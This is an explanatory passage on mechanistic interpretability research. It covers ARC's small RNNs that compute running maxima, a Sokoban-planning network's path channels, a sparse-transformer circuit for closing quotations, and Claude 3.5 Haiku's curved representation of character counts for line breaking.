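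The trained network does nearly the same thing. Because it contains only linear steps and ReLUs, the difference between its two scores has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ within each of six wedge-shaped regions of possible inputs. ARC proved from the weights that a₁ and a₂ are positive in every region. In four regions, checking which of the two is larger was then enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two regions contain the line x₁ = x₂, so the network is perfect there only if a₁ = a₂, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

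This difference tilts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. Since random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, the share that falls on the wrong side is

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the measured error rate. To measure such a rare error to within about 10% by sampling, someone would need roughly 1.3 million lists.

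The explanation uses about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones accounts for 14, comparing a₁ with a₂ in the four easy regions for 4, and finding them nearly equal in the other two for 22. ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC did not calculate how many bits of optimisation training supplied, so this conclusion is partly a judgement.

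Checking every region does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

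### A running maximum in two neurons

For the network with 432 parameters, Alignment Research Center researchers looked for groups of neurons that receive little input from the rest. They found that neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and on the new number. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − (n₂ + n₄))

Write m for the old sum n₂ + n₄. Neither neuron can be negative, so the new n₂ is just m. The new n₄ follows from the identity

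ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

which holds because both sides equal a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. With a = x and b = m, the new n₄ is max(x, m) − m, and the new sum is

m + max(x, m) − m = max(x, m)

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative, because both neurons start at zero.

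Neurons 6 and 7 update to approximately ReLU(n₂ − x) and ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x), where n₂ and n₄ are the values from before the new number x. By the same identity, adding x to neuron 7 gives the maximum of all the numbers so far. Adding x to neuron 6 gives the maximum of all the numbers except the previous one, because n₂ is one step behind.

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ | n₆ | n₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
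| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

In the last row, neuron 6 plus the latest number is 1.2, the second-largest number in the list. Leaving out the largest number always gives the second-largest. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the number before the latest one. ARC's hand-built network uses 22 units to leave out each of the ten numbers in turn.

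Someone reading only the activations would probably have missed this circuit. They would see neuron 4 switch on at 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0 and might label it "a new record", which is correct but does not show how the network stores the old record.

The explanation covers only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built version. ARC also ignored the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. The explanation therefore does not show why the accuracy is 95.3%. ARC says a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on a network of this size would be a major breakthrough.

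### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers posted partial explanations in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One fitted the recurrent input to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The fit was close (R² = 0.992) and consistent with ARC's account of neuron 6. If the number that neuron 6 leaves out was the largest, what remains is the second-largest. Otherwise, what remains is the largest. This reader did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

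The other reader proposed that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. In this account, an offset about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest or second-largest number comes first. Ablating almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy.

To simplify the analysis, the reader had set every number in each list to zero except the two largest. This made the spiral easier to see and raised the network's accuracy to 100%, which means that its mistakes on full lists depend on the eight smaller numbers. Someone replied to ask whether the argument could become an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. The reader then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step, which reduces the remaining steps to a single matrix for each pair of positions.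 This is closer to a deduction, but it still doesn't give an accuracy for full lists.

No solution to the 432-parameter challenge appears to have been published by early December 2026. ARC has instead worked on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares this work to the base case of a proof by induction. Handling each step of training would be the harder inductive step.

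For the base case, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The method tracks the means, the covariances and higher-order departures from a normal distribution. On non-recurrent networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, its best versions were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Very deep networks, narrow networks and trained networks remain open problems. The 432-parameter network is all three, because reading ten numbers makes it equivalent to a trained network ten layers deep and only 16 units wide.

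The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then ran a public contest to improve these methods and encouraged entrants to use language models. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the same task for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The contest's final phase, which closed in October 2026, still used random networks.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a stronger version of ARC's conjecture. The stronger version held that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. The counterexample leaves open whether some mechanistic method can always match sampling.

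### A network that plans box pushes

Sokoban players can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network with three convolutional LSTM layers, each of which runs three times before every move. Each layer keeps 32 channels per square, for a total of 96 across the three layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every square, so a person can interpret a whole channel at once.

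The group's 2024 paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used linear probes to read the network's plan. The probes predicted which way a box would move from a given square up to 50 steps ahead, with more than 90% accuracy. The paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the best.

In 2025, the researchers looked at all 96 channels by eye and found a simpler representation that could be read without probes. They labelled 75 channels. Twenty follow the future path of a box, ten follow the path of the agent and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels, and the other 16 mark objects or the next move. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box to the right across a square now and another box down from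 the same square later.

Small grids of weights called kernels extend these paths from the boxes and targets. Each kernel determines how much the neighbouring squares in one channel add to a square in another. Kernels that continue a path in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so paths tend to go straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing the part that led to the wall. Where two short-term paths leave the same square in different directions, other kernels make each path suppress the other until one dominates.

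This last mechanism changes the 2024 conclusion. In one level with two equally good routes, both were visible in the channels at first, and the kernels then eliminated one. The researchers found this competition between plans by reading the channels and weights directly, after probes had shown no clear sign of it.

### Testing the account of planning

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased each channel's memory from the previous step and let the network recompute its value from the current board. This disrupts the network less than setting the channel to zero throughout, because the network can still use the channel for short-term calculations.

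| Channels without memory | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, but the last row shows that the other channels also help solve levels.

They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. The agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, which partly explains their lower success rate. The earlier probes also gave weight to channels that correlated with the plan but did not control it.

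The researchers tested the explanation that negative values erase paths by making the negative values next to a planned path positive. If the explanation is right, the neighbouring part of the plan should survive. It survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

Two further experiments tested this account. If the network chooses whichever path connects first, it should sometimes choose a longer one. The researchers started it with two partial paths, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. It chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares instead, it chose the shorter one.

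The other prediction was that a network trained on 10-by-10 boards might lose long paths on larger boards, because a path's activation fades as the kernels extend it. On one kind of zigzag level, the original network failed on every board larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could trap the plan in a loop, so the change doesn't make the network reliable on boards of every size.

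The main structures also appeared in four networks trained from other random starts. To check this, the researchers replaced their visual labelling with a program that identified the categories they had found by hand, by scoring how well each channel predicted future moves. On the original network, the program recovered their labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, so a fair number of labels differed.

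### What the path channels leave unexplained

Twenty-one channels have no label, and the labels on others are incomplete. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the future moves, the average correlation was 66.4% for box channels, 48.0% for channels that combine directions, and 40.2% for unlabelled channels. These figures understate the fit, because a linear prediction cannot capture plans that are still forming or that the network later discards. Still, "combines several directions" seems to be a loose description, since the channels with that label scored not much higher than the unlabelled ones.

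Taufeeque and colleagues also report behaviour that they cannot explain. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, working on another and then returning to the first, but they do not know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

### How complete an explanation needs to be

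The researchers needed only a partial explanation of the Sokoban network to redirect its moves, predict when it would take a longer path and help it solve larger levels. They did not calculate its average success rate, which can be measured by letting it play. Accepting a partial explanation allowed them to study a far more capable system, with about 3,000 times as many parameters as the one ARC could not fully explain. This supports the pragmatic side of the interpretability debate that prompted ARC to publish its models. That side holds that most practical uses do not need a complete quantitative explanation.

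ARC wants a full explanation because sampling fails when a behaviour is rare but very harmful. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from what a model has learned, even if nobody has seen an example. The method of Wu and colleagues gives some evidence that this is possible in random networks. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no examples of such a rare event. The path-channel account cannot be used to estimate the probability of the Sokoban network's odd choices, because it does not explain what triggers them.

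A quantitative standard can also expose gaps in a plausible description. The leave-one-out maxima suggest a method that is 99% accurate, but the trained network makes nearly five times as many mistakes as that method would. A program of the kind MIPS extracts could solve the task perfectly without explaining any of the network's mistakes.

But an estimate can be good without including a description that people can understand. The method for random networks beats sampling without identifying what any unit does, and there is little reason to expect units with recognisable functions when the weights are random. ARC accepts this and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". It says it cares more about uses such as estimating rare events than about understanding for its own sake, and that even partial success could help with those uses.

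The Sokoban study is therefore the better example to follow for finding out what the parts of a network do, provided that researchers can measure how much of the network's behaviour its rules explain. One way would be to write the rules for extending, erasing and choosing paths as a program, run it on new levels, and count how often it picks the same move as the network. This would be a weaker test than predicting the success rate from the weights, but it would also show which levels to examine next.

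## Quotation and line length in transformers

Karpathy and colleagues picked out LSTM cells that followed quotations and line length. Researchers have since studied closely related behaviours in transformers, which carry no recurrent state and look back at earlier tokens through attention. Each token s has a key kₛ and a value vₛ, and the current token has a query q. An attention head computes

output = Σ wₛvₛ,  wₛ = exp(q · kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(q · kᵣ)

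so it mostly copies values from the tokens whose keys best match the query. A transformer therefore doesn't have to preserve a value through every character of a quotation. It can find the opening mark again whenever it needs it.

### Pruning a model to one task

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained sparsely connected transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This sparsity discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

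The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the code opens a string with (" or (' and the model has to close it with the same kind of mark. The LSTM cell tracked whether a quotation was open, but this task depends on which mark opened it. The opening mark also shares a token with the bracket before it, so opening and closing marks are different tokens. As with curly quotation marks, the model can complete the task without tracking whether the number of marks is odd.

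A pruning program finds the circuit, meaning the part of the model that performs the task. It gives each node an on–off switch, where a node is a neuron, a single coordinate of a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. The program adjusts the switches to minimise

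task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

If c is 0.0001, for example, switching off a node is worthwhile when it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001. Most small adjustments to a switch's setting change nothing, so there is no useful gradient, and the program uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. The circuit size is then set to give a loss of 0.15, at which the right answer typically gets a probability of 86%. Averaged over the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss.

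### Closing a string

The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening token. One is positive for both (" and (', so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for (" and negative for (', so it identifies the type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type forward. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

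A made-up example shows how this differs from a memory cell. Suppose q · k is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at every other token. With n other tokens, the opening mark's share of the attention is e⁸/(e⁸ + n), which is 98% for 50 tokens and 93% for 230. An LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.99 would keep only 10% of its value after 230 steps. The opening mark's share shrinks because attention is divided among more tokens, whereas the cell loses a fixed fraction of its value at every step.

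Dilution also caused errors in another circuit from Gao and colleagues, which measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole context. They predicted from this mechanism that a very long nested list would make the model close one bracket instead of two. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake.

### Testing the quotation circuit

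OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the quotation circuit is both sufficient and necessary. The model still closes strings almost perfectly when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average. When the researchers ablated the circuits and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks fell sharply. Gao and colleagues also checked that the query could be treated as a constant. Fixing it at one value on all kinds of code raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

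In ordinary code, the node that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually clear. The nine connections don't seem to explain the whole pattern. The head could still find the opening mark after the string had closed, so something else presumably returns the node to zero. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the missing part may be among the 32 that the circuit leaves out.

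Pruning can also produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories, and sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict *is* after "when leo went to the woods," and *when* after the same phrase about a girl. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of predicting *he* or *she*.

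In another test, Drori pruned a model using only sentences about one male and one female character. On sentences where both characters had the same gender, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits gave that pronoun almost no probability. These circuits had learned to pick the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second character.

Drori did not test the quotation circuit, and set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average value. Even so, given these results, a circuit's ability to perform a task after the rest of the model is pruned is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit. The case for the quotation circuit is stronger because the model also fails at the task without it, and because Gao and colleagues used patching to check their descriptions of its nodes.

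People did that checking by hand. Training and pruning ran automatically, but people also wrote the tasks, picked three of the simplest-looking circuits to explain, removed leftover nodes and named the other nodes. Each circuit took a researcher about a day.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated some of the naming by having a language model write short Python functions for each weight to predict where removing it would change the output. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a function that worked reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary transformer.

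For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The best function that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. A window of that size would still miss the opening mark of a long string.

Ordinary dense models may represent the type of quotation mark in a similar way. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

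### A curve for counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one and determine whether the next word will fit. Its tokens vary in length, so it can't count characters by adding one at each step, as a character-level LSTM could.

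The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variation among them. The ten features mark points along this curve, and for most counts two neighbouring features are active.

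A curve is useful because attention compares vectors by taking their dot product. Suppose a model stores the count n as (cos 2n°, sin 2n°) and the line width w in the same way. The dot product is then cos 2(w − n)°, which is largest when n = w. If a head first rotates the count by 10°, the result is largest when n = w − 5, five characters before the limit, whatever the width. If the model stored n and w as single numbers, their product would grow with both and would not indicate when n is close to w.

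A plain circle is imprecise because a one-character error changes the result by only 0.06% near its peak. More dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which separates nearby counts.

Haiku has several heads that compare the count with the width in this way, each with a different offset. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the combined output of three heads distinguishes them. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary 91% of the time ranked a position where the line should break above one where it shouldn't.

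### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters and whose next word, *aluminum*, would not fit. In three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this change in only the six directions changed whether the model broke the line. In a separate test, removing the main counting directions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, so these directions are fairly specific to predicting line breaks.

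The researchers also found that they could disrupt the model's prediction by putting @@ in the prompt, without changing the length of the line. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to @@, which separates sections in files that record changes to code, so the added @@ drew their attention away from the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction much more were mostly code symbols or separators.

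An automatic procedure produced the dictionary, but identifying the ten features took a lot of human work. The researchers had started with probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they had not yet separated character count from line width. An ordinary linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but this did not reveal that the model stored the count along a curve. Reading the features' top examples didn't help much either, because dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text they had wrapped themselves, in effect scoring each feature against a label they had chosen.

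### Other transformers

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open transformers, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 78% of the line breaks and Pythia-410M 64%, but GPT-2 XL, which is much larger than Pythia-410M, predicted only 20%. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more than size here. The stronger models had similar curves, which lay mostly within three directions. Automatic descriptions of their SAE features often missed the connection with position.

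In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its counting curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the right outputs. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the curve affects where the model places line breaks. But copying the improved curve into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something else too.

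### Comparing the transformers with the LSTM cells

The LSTM cell represents line length as a single number that falls as the line goes on. That could be enough for *War and Peace*, where lines break about every 70 characters and the network can learn a fixed threshold. Haiku has to handle many line widths, which may explain why it uses a curve instead. Both representations may become less precise on long lines. Haiku's features cover wider ranges at higher counts, and a cell that loses a fixed fraction of its value with each character changes by less each time.

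The studies differ in too many ways besides architecture to show that recurrent networks put a function in one unit while transformers spread it across several.

| | LSTM cells | Quotation circuit | Line breaking in Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | One novel or the Linux code | Python code | Many kinds of text |
| Input | Characters | Tokens | Tokens |
| Most weights forced to zero | No | Yes | No |
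| Search method | Looking at coloured text | Pruning for a chosen task | Learned dictionary, then tests on wrapped text |
| Result | Single cells | 12 nodes | Ten features along a curve |

Haiku is also much larger than the LSTMs. The search method alone could account for much of the contrast. Someone who colours text by the activation of one cell at a time can find only single cells, even if the network stores the same count in many others. Conversely, forcing most weights to zero makes a transformer more likely to use few neurons, and the quotation circuit identifies the type of mark with just one. Single neurons can be useful in ordinary transformers too. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from feed-forward neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE features.

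A fairer comparison would apply one method to both architectures. Researchers could average the *War and Peace* LSTM's cell values at each position in the line, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Haiku's activations, and check how many directions the averages vary along. If one direction captured nearly all the variation and lay mostly along the line-length cell, that would be good evidence that the cell holds the count largely by itself. No such study of a recurrent or hybrid model seems to have appeared by early December 2026.
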